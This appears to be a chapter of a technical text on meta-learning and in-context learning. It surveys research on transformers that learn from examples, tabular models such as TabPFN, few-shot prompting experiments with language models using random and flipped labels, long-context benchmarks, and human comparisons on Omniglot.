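Most few-shot methods have settings, such as a learning rate, that a handful of labelled examples cannot determine. A network avoids much of this problem if it reads the support set and a query as one sequence and outputs a label, without updating its weights or using a separate classifier. Researchers call this in-context learning because the examples are in the network's input, or context. Networks trained to do this on millions of tasks provide the strongest evidence that meta-learning can be worthwhile.

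### Training a network to be the learner

These networks are trained on the episodic objective of Vinyals and colleagues, which rewards correct labels for the queries given the support set, but the learner is more general. Prototypical Networks always assign a query to the class with the nearest average embedding, so training can only improve the embedding. Networks that learn in context are usually transformers, the architecture behind current language models, which repeatedly update each item in a sequence with a weighted average of other items. Matching Networks take one such average, over the support labels, while a transformer takes many in succession, and training determines what they compute.

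Probability theory gives the best possible answer. For a support set $S$ and a query $x$ with the hidden label $y$, the loss is lowest when the network's prediction is

$$q^*(y\mid x,S)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid S)\,p(y\mid x,\tau),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the tasks in the training distribution. The ideal learner considers every task that it might be facing, weights each by how common it was in training and how well it explains the labelled examples, and averages their predictions. Statisticians call this Bayesian prediction, with the training distribution as the prior. The formula also implies a limit, because a task that never occurs in training gets no weight, whatever the examples show.

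### Reading the examples or memorizing the labels

Large language models learn in context although their developers did not originally train them to. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data. They built sequences of eight labelled Omniglot characters followed by a query. Unlike in episodic training, each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could instead copy the label from those examples.

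Two tests showed whether a network relied on the examples it was given or on labels learned in training. The first used two unfamiliar characters, with four examples of each, and randomly labelled them 0 and 1, so the network could get the answer only from the examples. The second kept the training labels but left the query's class out of the examples, so the network had to recall the label from memory.

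Networks learned in context only when the data contained both bursts and many classes. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorization, and raising it to 12,800 by rotating and flipping characters continued the trend. Giving each class several possible labels and using more varied drawings of each character also favoured in-context learning. Accuracy on unfamiliar characters was only slightly lower than on familiar ones with new labels, so the networks had learned a procedure that carried over to new classes.

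Most networks either memorized classes or learned them from context, but language models do both. Chan and colleagues trained a network to do both by making some classes much more common than others, with the frequency of the class at rank $r$ proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, which is roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, the network memorized the ten most common classes and learned rare ones from context. With 12,800 classes, the top ten make up about 29 per cent of all appearances at that skew. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the in-context test, even with the same number of weights and a thorough search over settings.

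In-context learning can also disappear with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as the earlier experiments. Every training sequence was bursty, so the network could always succeed by copying from the examples. Even so, in-context accuracy declined after an initial rise, while the training loss kept falling and the network gradually shifted to memorization.

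With 256,000 labelled images in total, training on 12,800 classes of 20 images gave a higher peak and a slower decline than training on 1,600 classes of 160. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, but left the network with almost no memorized labels. Singh and colleagues suspect that the two strategies draw on the same limited capacity in the network, since the decline was smaller in wider networks. They did not test large language models, whose training data contain many rare words, which might delay the effect.

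Randomly reassigning the labels in every episode, as meta-learners usually do, removes the competition because memorized labels become useless.

### How many tasks are enough

Networks can also memorize whole tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with linear regression, where they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights $w$, and the network sees up to 16 inputs $x$ with noisy outputs $y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$. They trained the network on tasks from a fixed pool of $M$ lists and tested it on new lists.

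For the pool, the ideal learner is the Bayesian average above, which blends the memorized lists according to how well each fits the examples. For new tasks, the ideal is ridge regression, which considers every possible list. Suppose that there is only one weight, the pool contains just $w=1$ and $w=-1$, and the noise has variance 0.25. The learner sees one example, $x=1$ and $y=0.5$. The two candidates get weights in proportion to

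$$e^{-(0.5-1)^2/0.5}\approx0.607\quad\text{and}\quad e^{-(0.5+1)^2/0.5}\approx0.011,$$

so the blended estimate is 0.96. Ridge regression gives $0.5/(1+0.25)=0.4$. If the true weight is 0.5, more examples bring ridge regression closer and closer to it, but push the blend towards 1, the nearest weight in the pool.

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the trained transformer behaved like the blend, doing very well on the pool and badly on new tasks. With more tasks it became more like ridge regression, and with enough tasks it did nearly as well as ridge regression on new ones. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more sequences from the same pool made the network more like the blend, but above it, more sequences made the network more like ridge regression, even though the blend would have achieved a lower training loss.

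The number of tasks required grew only moderately with their complexity, from roughly 16,000 for tasks with eight weights to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. Penalizing large network weights lowered this threshold but made predictions worse. Adding layers or width to small networks raised the threshold, presumably because larger networks can memorize more tasks.

These numbers are for linear regression and don't carry over exactly to images or text. But they show that more data can make a meta-learner worse at new tasks if the data contain too few distinct tasks.

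### Learning from tables

These networks have been most successful on tables, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and the task is to predict one column from the others. Many real tables have only a few hundred or a few thousand rows. For two decades, the usual choice was gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. XGBoost and CatBoost are popular implementations.

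*TabPFN* (2022) introduced a transformer that learns a new table in context and handles up to 1,000 rows. Its developers trained it for 20 hours on about 9 million synthetic tables (18,000 batches of 512). *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version trained for two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, using about 130 million synthetic tables.

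To make a table, a program draws a random graph of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers into the nodes that have no causes and passes them along the edges, which apply small neural networks, decision trees or other functions and add noise. Some nodes become columns and another becomes the target. In a graph where A affects B and C, and C affects D, the table might have B and C as columns and D as the target, with A left out. The program feeds new random numbers through the same graph for each row, then distorts some columns and deletes some values to imitate the faults of real data.

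The transformer represents every cell separately and lets each cell exchange information with other cells in its row and with cells in the same column of other rows. Test rows use information from the labelled rows but not from one another, so the method is not transductive.

Hollmann and colleagues compared it with other methods on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, averaging results over ten random splits of each. The table shows the scores, scaled so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For classification, the underlying measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

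| Method | Classification, default settings | Classification, tuned | Regression, default settings | Regression, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.968 |
| CatBoost | 0.752 | 0.822 | 0.872 | 0.875 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and beat every single-model baseline, even when each baseline was tuned for four hours. TabPFN's speed is partly due to running on a graphics card, though the researchers found that using one did not help the baselines. The normalized scale magnifies differences, so on a dataset where raw scores range from 0.90 to 0.92, the 0.187 gap at default settings would be a raw difference of less than 0.004.

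In a more direct test of sample efficiency, TabPFN with half the training rows did about as well as default CatBoost with all of them. This comparison counts only the new table's rows. TabPFN also relied on earlier data, which included synthetic tables that required computation but no labeling, and real development datasets on which the researchers tuned the table generator and the default settings.

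In *iLTM*, Bonet, Comajoan Cara and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than 1,800 real classification tables to generate the weights of a second, smaller network for each new table. The training loss has the same episodic form, with one part of a table used to generate the weights and another to test them. They report better results than tuned boosted trees, but the system can also fit boosted trees to the new table and use them as features, so the improvement can't be credited to meta-learning alone.

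### Newer models and public rankings

*TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that its maintainers update as new models appear. They chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and ran 16 models about 25 million times. On small datasets, models like TabPFN and some ordinary neural networks trained on each table separately performed about as well as boosted trees or better. This result is more cautious than the comparison by Hollmann and colleagues, partly because the maintainers let each model combine several settings.

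Newer models have since widened the lead. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, describes a model that accepts up to a million rows. A variant that uses more computation on each table ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena. The standard model was 84 Elo points ahead of Google's TabFM, which also learns tables in context, and 130 points ahead of AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many conventional models. On the usual Elo scale, those leads mean winning about 62 and 68 per cent of comparisons. Prior Labs ran these tests itself, but the datasets and scoring are public, and competing developers now use the same approach.

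### New image classes in context

Good image embeddings already exist, which makes it harder for a learned learning rule to add anything. Fifty, Duan and colleagues tested how much one adds in *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (2023). Their system, CAML, keeps CLIP's image encoder frozen and trains a transformer on its embeddings, using few-shot tasks from ImageNet, fungi, everyday scenes and paintings. The transformer reads each support image's embedding joined to a code for its label. The codes are equally long and equally far apart, so no two labels are more similar than any other two. The order of the examples does not matter. CAML does no fine-tuning at test time.

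The table gives 5-way accuracies in per cent. "Nearest average" is Prototypical Networks on the same frozen encoder. The last column in each half gives results for the pipeline of Hu and colleagues, which also trains on each benchmark's base classes.

| Test images | Nearest average, 1-shot | CAML, 1-shot | Hu and colleagues, 1-shot | Nearest average, 5-shot | CAML, 5-shot | Hu and colleagues, 5-shot |
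|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 85.3 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-FS | 57.7 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 81.0 | 85.5 | 92.2 |
| Birds | 87.0 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| Aircraft | 62.4 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 79.1 | 89.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 22.7 | 21.5 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 22.2 | 32.1 |

Fifty and colleagues reported that CAML matched or beat the pipeline on 8 of 11 benchmarks without training on them. The pipeline used a different pretrained encoder, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the encoder from that of the learning method. CAML had also trained on ImageNet, which contains miniImageNet's test classes.

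The comparison with nearest average is cleaner because both methods use the same encoder. Over all 11 benchmarks, CAML scored 6.9 points higher on average than this baseline with one example per class and 1.9 points higher with five. On birds, aircraft and X-rays, which are further from most of its training tasks, it scored 1.5 points higher with one example and 2.2 points lower with five. Replacing CLIP's encoder with a larger one trained on more captioned images raised CAML's one-shot accuracy on aircraft from 63.3 to 81.8 per cent, far more than the transformer had added.

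CAML helps most when the task is unclear. Fifty and colleagues give an example in which the support images differ in both object and artistic medium. The task is to match objects if the query is a photograph of a tower, and media if it is a piece of embroidery. CLIP's embedding put the embroidery nearest to an oil painting, so the nearest-average rule got it wrong. CAML compared the query with all the examples together and chose the other embroidery.

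### Why meta-learning paid for tables

On miniImageNet, ordinary training on the base classes did about as well as meta-learning because it produced an embedding that also clustered new classes. This approach does not carry over to tables because, as Hollmann and colleagues point out, the same value can mean different things in different tables. A 7 might be a blood test result in one and a number of bedrooms in another, so a developer cannot merge the tables into one classification problem the way Tian and colleagues merged their image tasks.

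TabPFN also has a much larger supply of training tasks. A generator can produce a new table for every training step, with its own causes, noise and missing values, whereas miniImageNet's training episodes all reuse the same 64 classes. The results of Raventós and colleagues suggest that the larger supply matters, but no experiment has trained TabPFN on smaller pools of various sizes to find when it starts memorizing tables.

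Small tables also leave more uncertainty, because a few hundred rows may fit many different relations between the columns. Averaging over these relations is less risky than choosing one, and the training loss directly rewards it. A good image embedding leaves less uncertainty, especially with several examples per class, which would explain why CAML's advantage is smaller with five examples than with one.

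The baselines also differ, and those on tables were easier to beat. On miniImageNet, meta-learners competed with ordinary pretraining on the same images, whereas TabPFN competed mostly with methods trained from scratch on each table. Its lead therefore reflects the value of prior data as well as of meta-learning. The fairest comparison would be with a network pretrained on the same 130 million tables in some simpler way, but because tables share no classes or columns, it is not obvious what that would be.

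### Tasks unlike the training tasks

A network that learns in context depends on its training distribution, and most objections to it concern data outside that distribution. TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables with at most 2,048 labelled rows and 160 columns, yet it did well on real tables several times larger. Hollmann and colleagues still expected boosted trees to do better on tables with more than 10,000 rows and on regression problems with abrupt jumps.

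Later models handle more rows but don't always outperform XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares XGBoost with TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, on clinical data. TabPFN-3 scored higher on small tables about diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but the differences were smaller than the margins of error. XGBoost scored higher on two databases of intensive-care records (0.819 against 0.792 and 0.792 against 0.759), and those differences were well beyond the margins of error.

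Most benchmarks also split each table at random, so the test rows resemble the labelled ones, but users often need predictions for a new hospital or for next year. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that tests models on new groups and later time periods. Its lead author, Purucker, had also worked on TabPFN. According to Prior Labs, even the best earlier models that learn in context fell behind tuned conventional ones on this benchmark. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned neural networks trained on each table still did best on new groups, later time periods and large tables. Among tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matched the best rivals on new groups and later periods. For some of the grouped data, Prior Labs used a slightly different procedure that let its models see each row's group.

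Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on three such shifts. One task was to predict who votes in the southern United States using data from the other regions. Average accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell on every dataset, by between 0.003 and 0.060 depending on the shift. Models that did better on familiar populations generally did better on unfamiliar ones. The study did not test boosted trees, so it cannot show whether in-context learners lose more accuracy than other methods. Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real data gives no extra robustness, but they count TabPFN as trained on real data, while Hollmann and colleagues describe only synthetic training tables.

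Developers can address a network's weak points by widening its training distribution. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs adjusted its task generator towards wide tables, grouped rows, and columns with very many categories, where earlier results had been weak. Results improved on all three, but Prior Labs also enlarged the network and added new ways of encoding numbers, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the new tasks.

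## Experiments on few-shot prompting of language models

TabPFN's developers trained it to learn in context, whereas early language models acquired this ability as a by-product of training only to predict the next word of ordinary text. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, made the ability widely known. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model a few solved examples of a task as text, added a new question, and had it continue the text. On some benchmarks, it matched or beat models fine-tuned on thousands of examples.

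### GPT-3 with and without examples

Brown and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only a description of the task, and one-shot prompts added one solved example. Few-shot prompts included as many examples as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), usually 10 to 100. The researchers drew new examples at random from the task's training data for each test question, so that the score did not depend on a single set of examples. On multiple-choice questions they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, usually averaged per token to avoid penalizing long answers.

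The table gives some of GPT-3's accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing random symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have shifted in a cycle | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word from its reversed spelling | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
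| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million weights, each on 300 billion tokens of text. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. They took this as a sign that larger models make better use of examples. Accuracy on arithmetic rose abruptly. Given examples, the model with 13 billion weights got two-digit additions and subtractions right about half the time, while GPT-3 got 100 per cent of the additions and 98.9 per cent of the subtractions right.

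None of these scores count the 300 billion pretraining tokens as task data, and Brown and colleagues list poor sample efficiency during pretraining among GPT-3's limitations. They were also unsure whether the model learned tasks from the examples or recognized tasks it had already learned, and thought the answer varied by task. The word puzzles are artificial and GPT-3 could hardly do them without examples, so it probably learned those rules from the prompt. Its ability to translate must have come from the training text.

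The LAMBADA scores illustrate a third possibility, in which examples show the form of the answer. A passage can continue in many ways, and a prompt without examples does not indicate that the answer must be exactly one word. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make this clear. Scores were lower with one example than with none, perhaps because a single example did not establish the pattern.

### Choosing the prompt with extra labels

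More examples usually but not always improved results, so Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of examples on a separate labelled development set and used the best number for the test. They also compared prompt wordings on development sets. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that this method is not few-shot learning, because the labels used to choose the prompt are task data too. This is the text version of the problem that Luo and colleagues later called the validation set illusion.

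Perez and colleagues measured how much the extra labels contributed. They used LAMA, a test of factual recall that covers 41 relations, such as where a person was born. They gave nine models, ranging from 82 million to 175 billion weights, five examples of each relation. Each relation had about 12 alternative wordings on average, and they tried two ways of choosing among these wordings using only the five examples.

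- **Cross-validation** holds back each example in turn and measures how probable the model finds its answer.
- **Minimum description length** predicts each example from those that precede it in the prompt, so the first gets no help and the fifth gets four examples. It prefers the wording that makes the answers most probable overall.

Both methods chose wordings that scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, which the researchers identified using held-out labels. The chosen wordings closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a random choice. In 5 per cent of cases with that model, the chosen wording was about 40 per cent worse than average.

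The 5 to 7 points probably overstate what a careful user would have lost. Some of the wordings were automatic paraphrases or phrases mined from Wikipedia, so the average wording may be worse than one a person would write, and the best of 12 is a demanding standard. The proposed remedy, like a later one for validation images, is to give competing methods the same total number of labels.

### Random labels

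A model can score well on a few-shot test by recognizing a familiar task rather than learning it from the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this by putting 16 examples in the prompt and replacing each label with a random one from the same set of labels, so that a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". If a model learned the task from the pairs of text and label, its accuracy should fall sharply.

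"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (Min et al., 2022) reports that replacing the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones usually lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. The tests covered 26 datasets and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, though the two largest models ran on only six datasets. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. The 6-billion-weight GPT-J was an exception, with a drop of nearly 10 per cent on classification. Even prompts in which every label was wrong often kept over 90 per cent of the improvement that correct examples gave over no examples.

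Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples to find out what the models were using. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Scores fell by at most 2 points when the researchers instead chose the label that made the text most probable, since the model then never has to produce a label. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

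MetaICL, which had extra training on many supervised tasks in few-shot format, lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points with random labels, the smallest drop of any model compared. Training on episodes evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use the labels. If labels keep their usual meanings instead of changing at random in every episode, a model can often do well in training without using the pairing of inputs and labels.

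### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

In a two-class task, random labels are a weak test of whether a model follows its examples, because about half of them are correct by chance. Reversing every label is a stronger test, since a model that follows the examples should then get almost every answer wrong. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using six two-class tasks with 16 examples per class. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 per cent with correct labels and 22.5 per cent with reversed ones. Reversing all of its original answers would have given 9.7 per cent, so the model mostly followed the examples over the ordinary meaning of the labels.

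Small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models dropped to the level of guessing but not below it, so they stopped relying on the usual meanings without adopting the new ones. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent. Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning (further training on tasks written as instructions), never fell clearly below 50 per cent.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can use only by learning the pairing from the examples. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. Some tasks required very large models. In judging whether one sentence implies another, PaLM performed at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and much better than chance with 540 billion. Instruction tuning made models better at learning meaningless labels, raising the smallest PaLM's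 accuracy by 9.6 points, but it also made them less likely to follow examples that contradict a label's established meaning. This helps users whose examples contain labelling mistakes.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two processes. In task recognition, the model uses the example texts and the set of labels but ignores which label belongs to which text:

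$$p(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\})=p(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}).$$

Task learning means learning from the prompt's examples which labels go with which inputs. On 16 classification datasets, Pan and colleagues measured task recognition by giving the examples random labels. They measured task learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and leaving out any description of the task. They reassigned these replacements for every prompt, so none had a fixed meaning across prompts.

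With random labels and eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance, but accuracy barely improved with larger models or more examples. Accuracy with meaningless labels, such as "1" and "0", rose with both, though more slowly on harder tasks. With 32 examples, the largest models did much better with meaningless labels than with random ones. Pan and colleagues caution that a model might learn meaningless labels by matching them to concepts it already has, such as praise and complaint, which would be a more advanced form of recognition.

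Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities also compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition learned less well in context. This resembles the competition between memorized and in-context labels in the networks that Chan and colleagues trained on handwritten characters.

### Predictions after every example

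Min and colleagues measured accuracy, mostly at a single number of examples. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, recorded predictions at every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. This took no extra computation, because a language model gives a probability for every token in its prompt, given the tokens before it. The probability of the tenth label is therefore a prediction after nine examples, and one pass through a long prompt gives the whole learning curve.

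They also measured the probability given to the correct answer, which can change when accuracy does not. On a film-review task, random labels lowered the average log likelihood of LLaMA-2-70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, by 0.51, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct label by $e^{0.51}\approx1.7$. If that probability falls from 0.90 to 0.54 in a two-class task, the prediction is still correct.

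By this measure, LLaMA-2-70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks, by 0.04 to 0.80. Smaller models usually did worse too on tasks where the examples had helped them at all. Kossen and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Min and colleagues to the earlier study's reliance on accuracy, its fixed 16 examples, its mostly small models, and some tasks on which the models were probably close to guessing. The number of examples matters because random labels do more harm as examples are added.

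They also built a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of the researchers collected private messages they had written to each other, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. The LLaMA-2 models scored significantly better than chance and improved with more examples. They may already have been able to tell writers apart in general, but they could learn these two writers' styles only from the prompt.

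Even so, the models did not behave like ideal statistical learners. When the example labels contradicted the answers a model would have given without them, its performance levelled off before it had fully adopted the new rule, and extra instructions did not fix this. Examples near the end of the prompt also influenced the models more than earlier ones.

### What still applies to current models

All of these label experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Min and colleagues' result does not hold for much larger models, since the later studies found that the largest models of 2023 depended more on labels. The model sizes at which abilities appeared are also out of date. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in-context learning first emerged at around 100 billion weights, and the necessary size has kept shrinking as training methods improve.

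The effect of instruction tuning is worth retesting, because developers now train nearly all public models to follow instructions. If instruction tuning still makes models rely more on the usual meanings of labels, a few-shot test with familiar labels will overstate a current model's ability to learn from examples more than a test with arbitrary labels will.

The same book describes examples as activating knowledge that the model already has, which is close to task recognition. A theoretical result has a different emphasis. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that reading a context has the same effect on a transformer layer as a small temporary change to its weights. The core of the argument is short. Suppose that a weight matrix $W$ would receive the list of numbers $v$ without the context, and receives $v+\delta$ with it. Then

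$$W(v+\delta)=(W+\Delta W)\,v,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W\delta\,v^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

because $v^{\top}v=\lVert v\rVert^2$. The change $\Delta W$ is of the simplest possible kind, a matrix of rank one, and it disappears when the context does. This makes it plausible that a prompt can do some of the work of training. But the identity holds for any context, including one that merely reminds the model of a familiar task, so it can't settle how much a model learns from examples.

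### A learning curve that starts at zero examples

Testing a model without examples, as Luo and colleagues did with CLIP, gives the starting point of its learning curve. Write $a(k)$ for accuracy with $k$ examples. The gain from the examples is $a(k)-a(0)$, and as a share of the errors that were there to remove, it is

$$g(k)=\frac{a(k)-a(0)}{1-a(0)}.$$

Two of GPT-3's results show the difference this makes.

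| Task | $a(0)$ | $a(k)$, few-shot | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols from a word | 8.3% | 67.2% | 58.9 | 64% |
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 71.2% | 6.9 | 19% |

GPT-3's few-shot score was slightly higher on TriviaQA than on the symbol-removal task. Its zero-shot score was nine-tenths of its few-shot score on TriviaQA, but only an eighth on symbol removal. The examples in the trivia prompt could not have contained most of the answers, so they can only have helped the model retrieve or present facts it had already learned.

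A zero-shot score can underestimate what a model already knows. On WebQuestions, accuracy rose from 14.4 per cent without examples to 41.5 per cent with them, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of the answers were unusual for the model. It may have known many answers but phrased them in a way that scored as wrong. A clear description of the answer format, or a third measurement with random labels, reduces this problem. Suppose that a model scores 55 per cent with no examples, 70 with randomly labelled examples and 85 with correctly labelled ones. About 15 points of the gain come from seeing the kind of text and the possible answers, and another 15 from seeing inputs paired with their correct labels. This split is rough because random labels also do some harm in large models, so it overestimates the value of correct pairing.

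Subtracting $a(0)$ also does not remove every effect of the prior data. The test words in the symbol task were common English words, and a model that already knows how they are spelled needs only to learn the rule of dropping the symbols. A network that had never processed English could learn far less from the same hundred examples. Similarly, in the embedding calculation, the backbone determined how much one example helped. The corrected curve therefore measures how efficiently a particular model learns a particular task, given its prior data.

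### Hundreds of examples

By 2024, models could read prompts long enough for hundreds of examples, so researchers could test the effect of much larger numbers of examples. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that the performance of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generally rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of points. If accuracy were 50 per cent with one example and 60 with ten, for instance, it would reach 70 with a hundred. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved less steadily. The gain per tenfold increase is a convenient measure of sample efficiency, and Gemini's was higher than GPT-4o's on most of the datasets.

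Adding examples does not help on every task. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that Gemini kept improving on a dialogue-classification task and on tasks that depend mostly on knowledge, such as questions about dates. Two reasoning tasks, one of which involved tracking objects, did not benefit. Examples that contain only questions and answers leave out the reasoning steps in between, which may explain why adding more of them did little.

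### Learning from new manuals, rules and data

A model can also learn a task from a manual, a set of rules or a table of measurements in its prompt, which is useful when a user would struggle to write dozens of solved examples. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 500 long texts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Experts wrote the texts so that a model could not already know the contents, by inventing material such as the legal system of a fictional country, altering real facts and definitions, or using obscure and very recent documents. Inputs average about 10,400 tokens.

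In the benchmark's own zero-shot check, a model solved under 1 per cent of the tasks without the text. With the text, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent, and the average was 17.2 per cent. Almost the entire score therefore comes from the material in the prompt, unlike on TriviaQA. The models did worst on tasks that required them to find a pattern in data or reason inside a simulated environment, averaging 11.8 per cent. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks with laboratory-style experimental data and 16.8 per cent of those with observational records. The models were better at applying a rule from the text than at working one out from evidence, and few-shot benchmarks ask for something closer to the latter.

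The totals are low partly because an answer counts only if it meets all of a task's requirements, and each task has 16.6 on average. If a model met 95 per cent of the requirements and its errors fell at random, it would solve only about 43 per cent of such tasks. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery from a software manual, and the user demanded a function that would bypass the safety checks. The model correctly refused, because no such function existed, but its alternative plan left out the required airspace request. It met two of the four requirements and got no credit.

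*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined which requirements models missed. GPT-5.1, with a medium amount of reasoning, met 76 per cent of the requirements and solved 22.6 per cent of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by missing a single requirement. In three-quarters of those, it missed a local rule about the form or procedure of the answer, such as a prescribed warning label, rather than a fact. Meeting those rules would have raised the share of tasks solved by about 11 percentage points. Across the whole benchmark, 55 per cent of requirements concern such rules, 23 per cent concern content, and the rest are unclear.

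Most of the rules appear somewhere in the text but not in the question. None of twelve existing methods for finding relevant passages or checking answers improved the score by a full point. Asking the model to list the text's rules before answering, then check its draft against the list and repair it, raised GPT-5.1 to 28.1 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1 to 22.3. The lists covered 94 per cent of the rules in the benchmark's own requirements, so the model could find the rules when asked but often failed to apply them when it answered directly. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reported a similar gain from turning each text into reusable written skills, which raised GPT-5.1 from 21.1 to 25.8 per cent. Both methods left the weights unchanged, so the score from one prompt underestimates how much a model can learn from a text with more computation.

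The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones do better on related work. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) uses 65 tasks to test whether agents follow long instructions, again with strict scoring. At its release in June 2026, the best models passed about 22 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon reached 36.2 per cent.

An agent can also gather its own examples by attempting a task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) scores agents on two successive trials, with the first serving as the zero-shot baseline. Claude Opus 5 rose from 42.2 to 47.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 from 27.0 to 40.2. Sonnet used more than twice as many tokens on the second trial, so it is hard to tell how much of its larger gain came from learning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 20.3 to 25.3 with only 2 per cent more tokens, so little of its improvement can have come from using more tokens.

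## Comparisons with people, from Omniglot to ARC-AGI-3

A learning curve shows how much a system gains from examples. To judge whether that gain is large, researchers need to compare the system with another learner on the same task, usually people. These comparisons make the problem of prior data harder, because nobody can list everything an adult has already learned.

### Learning a character from one drawing

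Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum collected Omniglot to compare machines with people, and published the comparison in 2015. Forty people each saw a drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet. They chose wrongly 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for random guessing. The researchers' own system, Bayesian Program Learning, had an error rate of 3.3 per cent.

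The system represents a character as a small program for drawing it, and classifies a new drawing in roughly four steps.

1. From the training alphabets and their recorded pen strokes, it learns which pen movements are common, how many strokes characters tend to have, and how strokes join.
2. For the single example of each new character, it searches for sequences of strokes that could have produced the picture, favouring those that step 1 makes likely.
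3. It calculates how probable it is that each sequence, allowing for the normal variation of a hand, would produce the query drawing.
4. It picks the character with the highest probability.

One example is enough because the system has already learned from other characters which variations leave a character the same. The table gives percentage error rates on this task. The last column is for training on five alphabets instead of 30.

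| Learner | 30 training alphabets | 5 training alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3 | 4.2 |
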